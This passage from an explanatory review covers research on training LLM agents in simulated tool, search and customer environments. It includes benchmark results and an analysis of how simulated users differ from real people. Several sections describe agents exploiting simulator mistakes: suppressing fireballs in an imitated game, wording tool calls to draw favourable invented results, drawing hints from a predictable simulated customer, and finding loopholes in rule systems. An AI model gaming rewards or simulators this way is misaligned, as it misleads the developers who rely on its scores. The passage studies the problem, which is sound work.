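The specialised simulator was not enough in a second experiment, which used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to software. The researchers tested the agents on real software with two benchmarks, Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 applications, and MCPMark, which has 127 tasks checked by scripts.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
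|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulation without extra instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulation with instructions and hidden state | 36.1% | 33.8% |

The researchers based the instructions on runs in which strong agents had solved tasks in real MCP environments. From each run, they gave the simulator a starting state and a summary of what the agent could not see, such as database contents and permissions. They also specified how it should respond at each turn, including which errors to introduce, which results to hold back, and what final state the task required.

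The fall from 32.4% to 31.5% is small enough to be chance, so uncontrolled simulation probably had no effect on Tool Decathlon scores. The researchers attribute this to a lack of grounding, which made the replies too unreliable to learn from. That explanation fits, but the instructions both gave the simulator true information about the system and deliberately made the practice harder. The results don't show which mattered more.

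Even a simulator built from millions of recordings needed information about the particular system it was imitating, which supports the critics. But the practice tasks did not overlap with the test tasks, so the agent could not have succeeded by remembering the contents of a practice database. Success rose from 16.7% to 30.0% on file-handling tasks and from 25.0% to 42.9% on Notion, a note-taking application, but stayed at 17.4% on GitHub.

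### Worlds that are false by design

The Qwen researchers separated facts from ways of working most sharply by training search agents in 1,000 invented worlds. For each world, they collected real documents on a subject, designed a database to match, and had a language model fill it with 300 to 500 rows of consistent but fictional facts. They then queried the database for correct answers and wrote questions to fit them. One world had a 2029 smartphone ranking with real brands but fictional models. Automatic checks confirmed that prices and trends looked realistic and that a real search would not turn up the invented facts.

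When the agent searched, the simulator wrote results that agreed with the invented world. The test, WideSearch, has 200 tasks in which the agent gathers information from the real web and fills in a table. Its main score, F1 by item, combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of required entries it found. The 35-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3 by item and from 13.7 to 24.2 by complete row. A 397-billion-parameter agent's score rose from 70.1 to 74.0 by item and from 45.7 to 51.7 by row.

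A smartphone ranking from an imaginary 2029 cannot help an agent fill in a table about the real world, so the agent must have gained something else from training. The researchers suggest that it learned to reword queries, check several sources and combine partial results. Invented worlds also force the agent to practise these skills, because it cannot answer from memory. This is strong evidence that simulated training can improve an agent without teaching it true facts.

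The simulated worlds kept realistic prices, document types and trends, and their search results looked like real ones. These similarities may well have helped the agents on the real web, so the results don't show that training would work in worlds that were false in every respect. Fan and colleagues, whose agents learned by writing their own search results, likewise found that the agents could use real results as long as the format stayed the same.

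Other researchers have built invented worlds without a language model writing each reply, as Zhang and colleagues did for their SearchGym agent. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), a program creates fictional people, links them as relatives and friends, and writes an article about each from a template. Questions follow chains of up to seven links, such as "the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice". The program has the answer to every question, and repeating a search always returns the same articles. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a virtual web that mirrors the structure of the live internet but runs separately from it, so random disturbances do not affect training. Both papers treat realistic search as essential, but only *LiteResearcher* also calls for realistic content.

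Search skills seem to help with other tasks too. *Iris* (2026) trained agents on questions that a reference model could not answer from memory but could answer once it had the evidence. Its training data and search models also improved general tool use and office work. The paper suggests that search teaches an agent to act on incomplete information, which many other tasks require. The questions came from a collection of real web pages, so the result supports the idea that habits transfer between tasks, but it is not evidence about simulation in particular.

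In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter customer service agent on 5,000 airline and retail dialogues, using a language model to simulate tool replies missing from the dialogues. On τ²-Bench, the agent improved from 30.0% to 33.0% on airline tasks and from 43.6% to 54.2% on retail. The largest gain was in telecoms, from 22.4% to 37.0%, although the training data had no telecoms tasks, so the agent could not have learned telecoms facts from it. But when the TRUSTEE researchers tested Simia's agent, it did worse at telecoms after its airline and retail training, which shows that this kind of transfer is not automatic.

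A more direct test would measure memorised knowledge before and after training. *SynthWorlds* (2025) offers a way to do this by setting the same tasks in two matching worlds, one with real names and one with invented names. Memorised facts help only in the real-name world, so the difference between the two scores measures how much they contribute. If training raised both scores by the same amount, the agent would have gained skill, whereas if only the real-name score rose, it would have gained facts.

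### Simulated search against live search

The Qwen researchers also compared training in their invented worlds with training on a live search engine. Both agents started from the same 35-billion-parameter model, and the comparison covers the first 60 steps of training. The agent trained in simulation reached 50.3 on WideSearch, and the one trained on live search reached 45.6.

The agents' behaviour differed more than their scores. Both learned to search less, making about 3.5 searches per task instead of 5. At first, both opened about 2.5 web pages per task to read in full. By the end, the agent trained in simulation opened 4.0 and the agent trained on live search opened 1.5.

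The researchers caused this difference deliberately by telling the simulator to write previews that hinted at the answer without giving it, and to mix highly relevant results with less relevant ones. An agent that read only these previews would fail, so the agent trained on them learned to open pages. Real previews often contained enough information, so the other agent learned to skip the pages. Each agent learned the effects of actions in its own environment.

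Supporters of simulation would say this shows that a simulator can teach a skill that the real environment encourages too little. Careful reading helps on WideSearch, which requires complete tables. Critics would say the agent learned something untrue about real search, where previews do often contain the answer. The false lesson was useful here because the researchers knew thoroughness mattered and built it into the simulator's instructions. The same habit would waste time and money on a simple question whose answer is in the first preview.

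The 4.7-point advantage is also less general than it looks. The live-search agent might have caught up after more than 60 steps. The invented questions have no answers on the real web, so the two agents must have practised on different questions. A developer could also shorten the previews from a live search engine, which might teach the same habit with real pages. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of controlling the practice environment than for the value of replies written by a model.

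### Learning to predict what happens next

The Qwen researchers also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict the effects of actions. They gave it the history of a recorded run and the next action, and rewarded it for predicting what the environment returned. Each exercise was a single prediction, with no tool calls. The researchers then tested the model as an agent without further training.

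| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch, by item | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The prediction training included no OpenClaw or function-calling data, yet the last three scores rose by 9 to 11 points. The WideSearch score rose by 12.8 points without any practice at searching, compared with 16.3 points after practice in the invented worlds. Much of the gain from the invented worlds may therefore come from a general skill in anticipating and reading results rather than from search technique. Some of the improvement could also come from extra practice at careful reasoning of any kind. An equal amount of training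 on an unrelated task would test this.

The researchers did find that the model's predictions improved. On command-line tasks, the predictions it stated were right 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% after. In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages for a mailing list. Before the training, the model assumed that the server consulted its routing rules before checking whether the recipient existed, and it kept changing the wrong settings until time ran out. Afterwards, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, added the missing addresses and completed the task.

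An agent needs facts about real software, such as the order of the mail server's checks, as well as ways of working. The model may have learned this order during the prediction training, or it may have picked it up earlier from manuals and then become better at using it. Either way, this was not simulated training, because the correct results in the recordings came from real environments.

Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to teach little of this kind. In *Echo*, Microsoft researchers trained agents on real command lines and measured how well they predicted the output of commands issued by a stronger agent. Standard training with GRPO raised a 14-billion-parameter agent's success on held-out tasks from 35.3% to 60.3% but barely changed its predictions. When the researchers also trained the agent to predict the real output of its own commands, its prediction error on those tasks fell from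 0.24 to 0.07, and its success rate rose to 65.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it solved 10.8% of tasks in a single attempt, compared with 5.2% after standard training.

Prediction did not always help much. An 8-billion-parameter agent that had already learned from expert demonstrations improved only from 7.6% to 7.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. When the researchers gave prediction too much weight, training could collapse, with the agent issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful.

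Imitating good actions can even damage an agent's knowledge of their effects. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 50,000 recorded command-line runs. Models trained to predict only the agent's actions became worse at predicting the computer's output than they were before training. Models trained to predict both the actions and the output solved a similar number of tasks at first. But after both groups had the same reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on both solved 7.2% of tasks in one attempt, compared with 5.6% for the one trained only on actions.

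With 8 billion parameters, the model that had learned both was less likely to succeed on a single attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but more likely to succeed at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). Knowledge of effects apparently left it with more alternatives to try, which helps when an agent can try again.

Two other methods use the same kind of signal. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes training that compares a predicted state with the real one by meaning rather than exact wording. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* reports that agents scored higher after the same reinforcement learning if they had earlier training of this kind, which included predicting results.

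All these methods depend on output from a real environment. If a simulator wrote the output instead, the agent would learn to predict the simulator, including its mistakes. It would also practice writing invented records, so it would lose the protection that ordinary reinforcement learning gives against learning false facts.

### One model as both agent and environment

In the extreme case, one model both acts and writes the environment's replies. *EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls this *world rehearsal*. The model makes a tool call, switches roles to write the tool's response, and then uses that response to choose its next action. At the end, a program or another language model scores the attempt. Each action and reply receives the score of the whole attempt, minus an average computed separately for each role. Training on both roles updates the same weights.

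On τ²-Bench, they compared several versions of an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Standard GRPO | 31.2% |
| Rehearsal, with separate models for the two roles | 35.5% |
| Rehearsal, with one model for both roles | 36.7% |

Xu and colleagues argue that sharing one set of weights between the agent and the simulator lets the agent absorb how environments respond. But using separate models for the two roles already gained 4.3 points over standard training, and sharing weights added only 1.2. The benefits also varied. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse at telecoms tasks, falling from 20.8% to 17.3%. A 4-billion-parameter model improved by less than a point overall, and its score for multi-turn tool use on the Berkeley leaderboard fell from 37.3% to 29.6%.

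A test in which the model rehearsed before acting gives better evidence that it learned something about replies. The model simulated each task twice, summarised what it had learned and then made one real attempt. In a single run of the benchmark, rehearsing raised its τ²-Bench score from 31.4% to 38.0%. The score reached only 32.2% when the untrained model wrote the simulated replies. The trained model's rehearsals were therefore more useful, but the benchmark scored only the final actions, not the accuracy of the rehearsed replies.

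The training used no real tools, but much information came from outside the agent. Its tasks came from the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built for *CM2*. They started with 310,000 dialogues generated by a language model, and used GPT-5 to discard faulty ones and write checklists for judging success. EnvACE's published prompt for writing replies also includes tool descriptions and, where available, earlier calls with their recorded results. The prompt labels these results "ground-truth", but they come from model-generated dialogues.

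As with TRUSTEE's agent, the gains must therefore consist of ways of working and of language models' existing expectations about tools. The result supports the idea that an agent can improve its habits without contact with real systems, but the improvement is modest.

Training does not directly check whether a rehearsed reply is true. The prompt tells the model to reject calls to missing tools and calls with invalid arguments, which it can verify from the tool descriptions. For everything else, the model is rewarded when the whole attempt succeeds. For example, a customer might give a wrong booking number and the model, playing the database, might return a valid booking anyway. If the judge accepts the outcome, training makes both the careless action and the false reply more likely. Xu and colleagues caution that a rehearsed reply is a prediction and "not a verified fact about the world",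 and they recommend real execution and checking wherever mistakes would be serious, as in finance.

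## What happens when an agent exploits a simulator's mistakes?

When a simulator wrongly accepts a careless action, the agent earns a reward and takes that action more often. Training therefore steers the agent towards mistakes that work in its favour. Mistakes that make valid actions fail tend to stay hidden, because the agent soon stops trying those actions.

A simulator's mistake can strongly affect training even when it is rare. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds, and only because the simulator accepted a command that the real software lacks, like the "put" command in the household runs. GRPO gives that attempt a weight of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If two of the eight had succeeded, each success would have received only about +1.7.

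### The best-looking of 100 plans

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 plans, each of which succeeds half the time. The simulator's estimates of their success rates have random errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 100 such errors is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. The best-looking plan therefore has an estimated success rate of about 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.75, but it still succeeds only half the time. Although the simulator's estimates are right on average, the agent gets this inflated estimate because it chooses the plan the simulator overrates most.

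The overestimate grows as the agent searches more plans. The best-looking of 10 plans seems worth about 0.65, and the best-looking of 10,000 about 0.89. If the simulator's errors were random and independent in every episode, trying each of the 100 plans 100 times would reduce the winner's apparent worth to about 0.53, but repetition doesn't help if the simulator makes the same mistake every time.

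Real plans differ in quality, so selection usually brings some true gain as well. If the plans' true values also vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest simulated score is about 0.85, and that plan's true value is about 0.68. An agent can therefore improve in reality, but by less than its simulated score suggests.

### A game without fireballs

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an agent that trained inside a neural network's imitation of a video game and learned to exploit the imitation's mistakes. In the game, monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting during some runs. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain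 way. Neither trick works in the real game.

To keep agents from exploiting the imitation's mistakes, they made it less predictable by raising its *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
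| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent moving at random scored 210 in the real game. When the simulator's temperature, which controls its randomness, was set to 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent could not learn to dodge. Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back and made the simulator's mistakes harder to exploit reliably, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn from.

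The scores in the imitation fell steadily as the temperature rose. A developer who chose the temperature by those scores would have picked 0.10, which gave the worst agent. Only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was best.

### How large the gap can be

Theorists have proved limits on how far simulated and real results can differ. An agent's *return* is its total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. Let J_sim(π) be the expected return of policy π in the simulator, and J_real(π) its expected return in the real environment. *MOPO* (2020), a paper on learning from a fixed set of recordings, proves a result that can be written as

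|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ ( 2γ R_max / (1 − γ)² ) × ε(π)

As in DreamGym's theorem, γ sets how quickly later rewards lose value and R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, though here R_max also limits the size of negative rewards. The term ε(π) is the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the simulated and real probabilities of what follows an action. The average covers the steps the agent takes inside the simulator, with later steps counting for less. The result assumes that the simulator scores each step correctly and is wrong only about what happens next.

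The proof adds up the effect of errors at each step. A wrong reply leaves the agent in a different state from the one the real system would have produced. The discounted reward from the rest of the episode lies between −R_max / (1 − γ) and R_max / (1 − γ), so an error of size ε changes its expected value by at most 2ε R_max / (1 − γ). Summing these changes over all steps, with weights γ, γ² and so on, multiplies the bound by γ / (1 − γ).

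If γ is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε(π) is 0.01, the two returns can differ by at most 1.8, while the highest possible return is 10. At an ε(π) of 0.06, the limit exceeds 10, so it no longer restricts the difference. The actual difference can be much smaller than the limit because some mistakes, such as an invented birthday, add to ε(π) without affecting the reward.

Unlike DreamGym's theorem, which depends on the simulator's largest error anywhere, this one depends on the errors the agent encounters. Its limit therefore rises if training moves the agent towards situations where the simulator overstates the agent's success.

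Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, prove a related bound with separate terms for the simulator's error on recorded behaviour and for how much the policy has changed since that behaviour was recorded. Taken literally, one version of the bound implies that the simulator shouldn't be used at all. Their measurements were more encouraging, because with more training data the simulator's error grew more slowly as the policy changed. They also found that short simulated runs starting from real states avoided the exploitation that can ruin longer ones.

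*MOPO* defends against this differently, by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the simulator is likely to be wrong. It trains several simulators and uses the largest uncertainty among their predictions to estimate the error. This worked well on a standard set of control tasks, though the paper acknowledges that the estimate comes with no guarantee. Language models can confidently make the same mistake. In the EnvSimBench tests, three models wrongly rejected the same wildlife sightings, so a penalty based on their disagreement would have missed the error.

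### A simulated customer with predictable habits

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent can exploit a simulated user. In its training tasks, the agent works on a real database that enforces the business rules, and a program computes the reward by comparing the database with the correct end state. Only the customer is simulated, by DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent cannot earn a reward for a refund that never happened, but it may learn to get unusually helpful answers from this particular customer.

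Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with a simulated customer at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its replies nearly predictable, and once with the customer at 1.0. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward, and earned it faster. They then tested both agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and with GPT-4.1, which neither agent had encountered in training.

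With GPT-4.1, the score of the agent trained on the predictable customer rose and then fell. On retail tasks, it peaked at around training step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply, while the training reward stayed high. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the same agent's score did not fall. The agent trained on the more varied customer earned less in training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually overtook the other agent's. The paper plots these results without listing the scores, so it is hard to say how far the first agent's score fell.

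The higher training reward is weak evidence that the agent exploited the simulator, since a predictable customer may be easier to serve. The fall in its score when GPT-4.1 played the customer is better evidence, because the agent was getting worse at the same kind of task. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it learned phrasings that drew extra hints from DeepSeek-V3.2, but we can't tell from the scores alone which habit was responsible.

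Testing with a second model is like asking another simulator to rate the best-looking of the 100 plans. If its errors are unrelated to the first simulator's, it will rate that plan at 0.5 on average, which is the plan's true value. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will still rate the plan at about 0.63 on average. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be correlated, and a test with a second model can miss some of the exploitation.

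This affects LOGIGEN's main result, in which a 32-billion-parameter agent's score on τ²-Bench rose from 40.7% to 79.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, and the paper's own experiment shows that testing with the same simulated customer can hide the problem. But the agent trained at the safer temperature of 1.0, so the gain may well hold with other customers.

### A faulty simulator or a real loophole?

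An agent may also score unexpectedly well because it has found a loophole that exists outside the simulation too. For *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems to study this. They based 32 on real rules, such as those for airline tickets and drug patents, and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes.

The agent, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan for earning as many points as possible. Its instructions did not ask for loopholes. Gemini 3 Flash then matched the plan to actions on a fixed list, worked out their effects from a written description, and added up the points. The agent never saw the list or the description. Whenever a loophole worked, the system added a rule against it, so the agent had to find another.

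After 60 attempts per rule system, the trained agent had rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments closed, and 91% of its strategies matched a real amendment. The same model found only 43% of the loopholes when it saw the growing list of rules but its weights stayed fixed. One airline plan matched nine of the ten amendments and included hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the connection.

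Hidden-city ticketing would save money on a real airline too, so an agent that scores well by using it isn't exploiting the simulator. The agent might still have learned to write plans that Gemini overrates. To test this, Liu and colleagues collected 441 pairs of plans. Each pair contained two plans for the same prompt, one that had scored points and one that had not. They showed the policy model each pair in both orders and asked which plan the scoring system would prefer.

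It chose the successful plan 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 66.0% of the time when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it mostly favoured the first plan. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent had learned about the rules rather than the simulator's preferences.

The check is weaker than it looks, because an agent can exploit a simulator without being able to predict its verdicts. The controller that stopped Ha and Schmidhuber's simulated monsters from firing had only 1,088 weights and could not have answered a question about the game. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scored well, whether or not the model can explain why. The paper also doesn't specify whether "the policy LLM" used in the check was the model before or after training. If it was the model before training, it had not yet had a chance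 to learn how the simulator tends to behave.

The match with real amendments is stronger evidence, since a quirk of Gemini's would rarely match a loophole that the agent's prompt did not mention. However, some of these loopholes are well known, and the model may have remembered them from its training text. On 20 fictional rule systems, the trained agent found 52% of the planted loopholes, while the untrained model found 61% by writing 60 plans at once.

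The simulator also made mistakes that an agent could have exploited. Two human annotators checked 46 plans in which Gemini had recorded at least one action, and both accepted its interpretation in only 34. The study shows that an agent can find real loopholes using an imperfect simulator, but some of the reward may have come from the simulator's mistakes.

### When the simulator also gives the grade

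Simia leaves more room for exploitation because o4-mini both invents results and judges them. In their published prompt, Li and colleagues tell o4-mini to base invented results on the agent's request, so the request helps determine what exists in the simulated world.

Suppose a customer wants a refund that the airline grants only to passengers with travel insurance. The agent calls a tool to confirm the insurance, and the simulator, which has no record to consult, replies that the customer is insured. The judge then reads a transcript in which the agent checked the condition and followed the rules, and gives a reward of 1. Training would make the agent more likely to word its tool calls in whatever way tends to get a favourable answer, but a real database would give the same answer however the call was worded.

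Under the grading instructions, the judge checks whether the agent handled the tools' responses correctly and takes the responses themselves as given. The judge can spot a malformed tool call from the text alone, but an invented insurance policy is harder to catch because the judge has nothing to compare it with.

In the example of the 100 plans, adding a judge with errors as large as the simulator's but unrelated to them would raise the best-looking plan's estimated chance of success from 0.75 to about 0.85. If the judge made the same errors as the simulator and the two sets of errors added up, the estimate would rise to 1.0, though the plan's true chance of success would still be 0.5.

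Keeping the judge's weights fixed prevents the drift that made a self-trained judge reject nearly everything, but it also lets the agent exploit the same errors throughout training. Replacing the judge with a program that checks the final state, as in LOGIGEN, removes the judge's errors but not the simulated user's.

### Practising under deliberate disturbances

Robotics researchers have long dealt with imperfect simulators by training robots under many different settings of friction, mass and lighting, so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range of conditions the robot has trained on. This is called *domain randomization*. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; also published as *When Simulation Lies*, 2026) applies the idea to agents that use tools. Its "simulation" is a set of clean benchmark tasks rather than a language model that writes replies, so the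 study tests domain randomization but not simulator exploitation itself.

One study created 22 kinds of disturbance for 199 tasks, each based on a reported software bug or a published study. Four kinds alter the text the agent reads, for example by adding typing errors. Six add confusing tools, such as a second tool with the same name. Six make it harder to choose between similar tools, for example by giving the more expensive one a name that ends in "Budget". The last six make the agent's first tool call fail, for example with a timeout, to test whether it retries correctly.

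Across 21 models, typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, and confusing tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20. Failed calls lowered it by about 30 points and misleading information by about 40. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Failed calls lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 38 points, compared with 29 for Qwen3-8B.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 4,000 disturbed examples and compared it with a model trained the same way on clean ones. The disturbed examples covered 16 of the 22 kinds of disturbance and left out the failed calls. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost to each group of disturbances.

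| Disturbance | Loss after clean training | Loss after disturbed training |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Confusing tools | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Misleading information | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Failed first call (not in training) | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Accuracy on clean tasks hardly changed, with the two models scoring 63.8% and 64.3%. Overall accuracy on disturbed tasks rose from 40.4% to 46.3%, compared with 50.2% for o4-mini.

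The model improved on failed calls, which is surprising because it had never practised them. After a failed first call, it completed 41% of tasks, up from 32%. It gave up without another call in about 240 cases, down from 380, but wrong second calls rose from 428 to about 460. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had become more persistent, which fits these figures.

Most of the benefit still seems to depend on practising the kinds of disturbance the model will later face. Training a model only on altered text and confusing tools raised its accuracy on tasks with misleading information from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included misleading information raised it to 30.3%. The bug reports therefore mattered because they supplied outside information about how real tools go wrong.

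Varying a simulator discourages exploitation for a related reason. A trick that relies on one quirk becomes unreliable when the quirk appears only some of the time, while a sound habit keeps working. In the example of the 100 plans, averaging the estimates of four simulators with unrelated errors would lower the apparent value of the best-looking plan from 0.75 to about 0.63. But if all four accept a "put" command that the real software lacks, the agent will learn to use it no matter how much the rest of the simulation varies.

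## How do simulated users differ from real people, and does it matter for training?

In the LOGIGEN study, an agent trained with one simulated customer did worse when a different model played the customer. Both customers were language models, so the experiment could not show how the agent would have done with people. Several 2026 studies replaced the simulator with people while keeping the agent and tasks the same. One asked people to compare assistants that had trained with different simulators.

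### How simulated customers talk

τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, has 165 airline and retail tasks. Each one describes a customer and what the customer wants, and a language model normally plays the part. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, gave it to 451 American adults instead. Three separate groups of people worked through the tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators: 18 commercial models, nine open ones, and four that other teams had fine-tuned to behave like people.

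The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four cover the customer's conversational style, how quickly the customer gives information, requests for clarification, and reactions when something goes wrong. The fifth compares the agent's success rates with simulators and with people, and the sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people give the agent afterwards.

The four scores for talk come from simple counts, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer. If M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people, the score for that count is

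100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

which reaches 100 when the two figures are equal. The table applies the formula to GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| change the request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

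One group of people scored 92.7 on the overall index when compared with another group, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The simulator was weakest on style, where it scored 45.1 and people scored 87.4. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight messages. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full, friendly sentences and finished in three. In another task, the agent pulled up a reservation for the wrong trip. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right reservation, but still told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one.

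Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found similar habits in simulated customers when they compared them with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated customers used polite words in 39.2% of their messages and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 19.9% and 9.8% for people.

The people in both studies were paid to play a part, so they may have been more patient than a real customer with a broken air purifier. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants strayed from their instructions or filled in the survey carelessly. Their human conversations are therefore probably tidier than those of real customers, and the true gap between simulated and real users may be wider. However, the error-reaction score is a crude measure because it counts accusing words whether or not the agent has made a mistake.

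### Does the agent succeed as often?

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The agent's job is easier when a customer supplies every detail at once and stays calm after a mistake. The agent did worse with the four fine-tuned simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following a complicated role, not to greater realism.

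*MIMESIS* reports an even larger gap. A GPT-5.5 agent completed 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench tasks when one of three leading commercial models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% for the older GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* took the figure from their study, some of the 20-point gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs as both agent and customer, from never to always. GPT-4o then served people on the same tasks. On the hardest tasks, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants, so the simulation had overstated their difficulty. On tasks it had completed in three of five simulated runs (60%), it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with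 people.

Chance explains part of the difference on the hardest tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20% still fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so the agent had some chance of completing some of the tasks labelled 0%. Chance doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39%. The agent averaged about 68% across all the retail tasks with a simulated customer, so chance errors in sorting the tasks should have made the second measurement higher. However, each level had only three tasks.

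The conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real customers and 45 with simulated ones. Real customers caused 62.2% of the failures in their conversations, for example by misunderstanding the task or doing only part of it, and the agent caused 24.5%. In the simulated conversations, the customer caused 40.0% and the agent 48.9%. An agent that practises only in simulation therefore gets more practice at avoiding its own mistakes than at recovering from a customer's.

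### The people agents serve worst

Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups, defined by age and by dialect or country. Agents succeeded least often with speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 39.4%, compared with 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English. The difference was widest among people over 55, at 33.4% against 52.1%, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers controlled for education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

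All the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black and all the speakers of Standard American English were white, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups. Language may have played a part, since the agent more often took the right kind of action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of tasks) than for speakers of Standard American English (25.2%).

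Simulated customers predicted agents' success less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The gap between simulated and real success rates, averaged across difficulty levels, was 20.3 percentage points for the first group and 11.7 for the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points for both speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian participants, compared with 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. Agents succeeded about equally often with participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria, at rates from 43.5% to 46.2%.

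Seshadri and colleagues tested a finished agent, so they did not measure whether simulated training makes these differences worse. But developers cannot detect the differences from simulated training alone, because an agent can keep improving with its simulated customers while still failing the people they represent least well.

### Kinder ratings

A simulated user often provides the agent's reward as well as talking with it. Zhou and colleagues had people fill in a survey after each task, and had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed 1.11 points higher on average than people did, on a scale from 0 to 2. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, and its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

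Training on GPT-5.1's ratings would do little to make an agent less robotic, because GPT-5.1 already rated it as natural. A judge can share the simulator's mistakes, and it can also be too lenient about things that only a person would mind.

Replacing the judge with a program doesn't solve the problem either. τ-bench's program compares the final database with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement may arise because customers can't see the database and may believe that a refund went through when it did not, or because some of the benchmark's tasks and rewards are faulty, as later audits found. But conversations that scored 1 and those that scored 0 received almost the same ratings for efficiency,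 smoothness and other qualities, so the reward gives an agent almost no information about what the customer thought of the service.

### A narrower range of people

Real users differ from one another, so a simulator that perfectly imitated a typical user would still miss most of them. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measures how well 24 simulators cover the range of real user behavior. The study started from conversations about coding and writing in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and chatbots. A model inferred each person's goals, and each simulator then pursued those goals with a new assistant.

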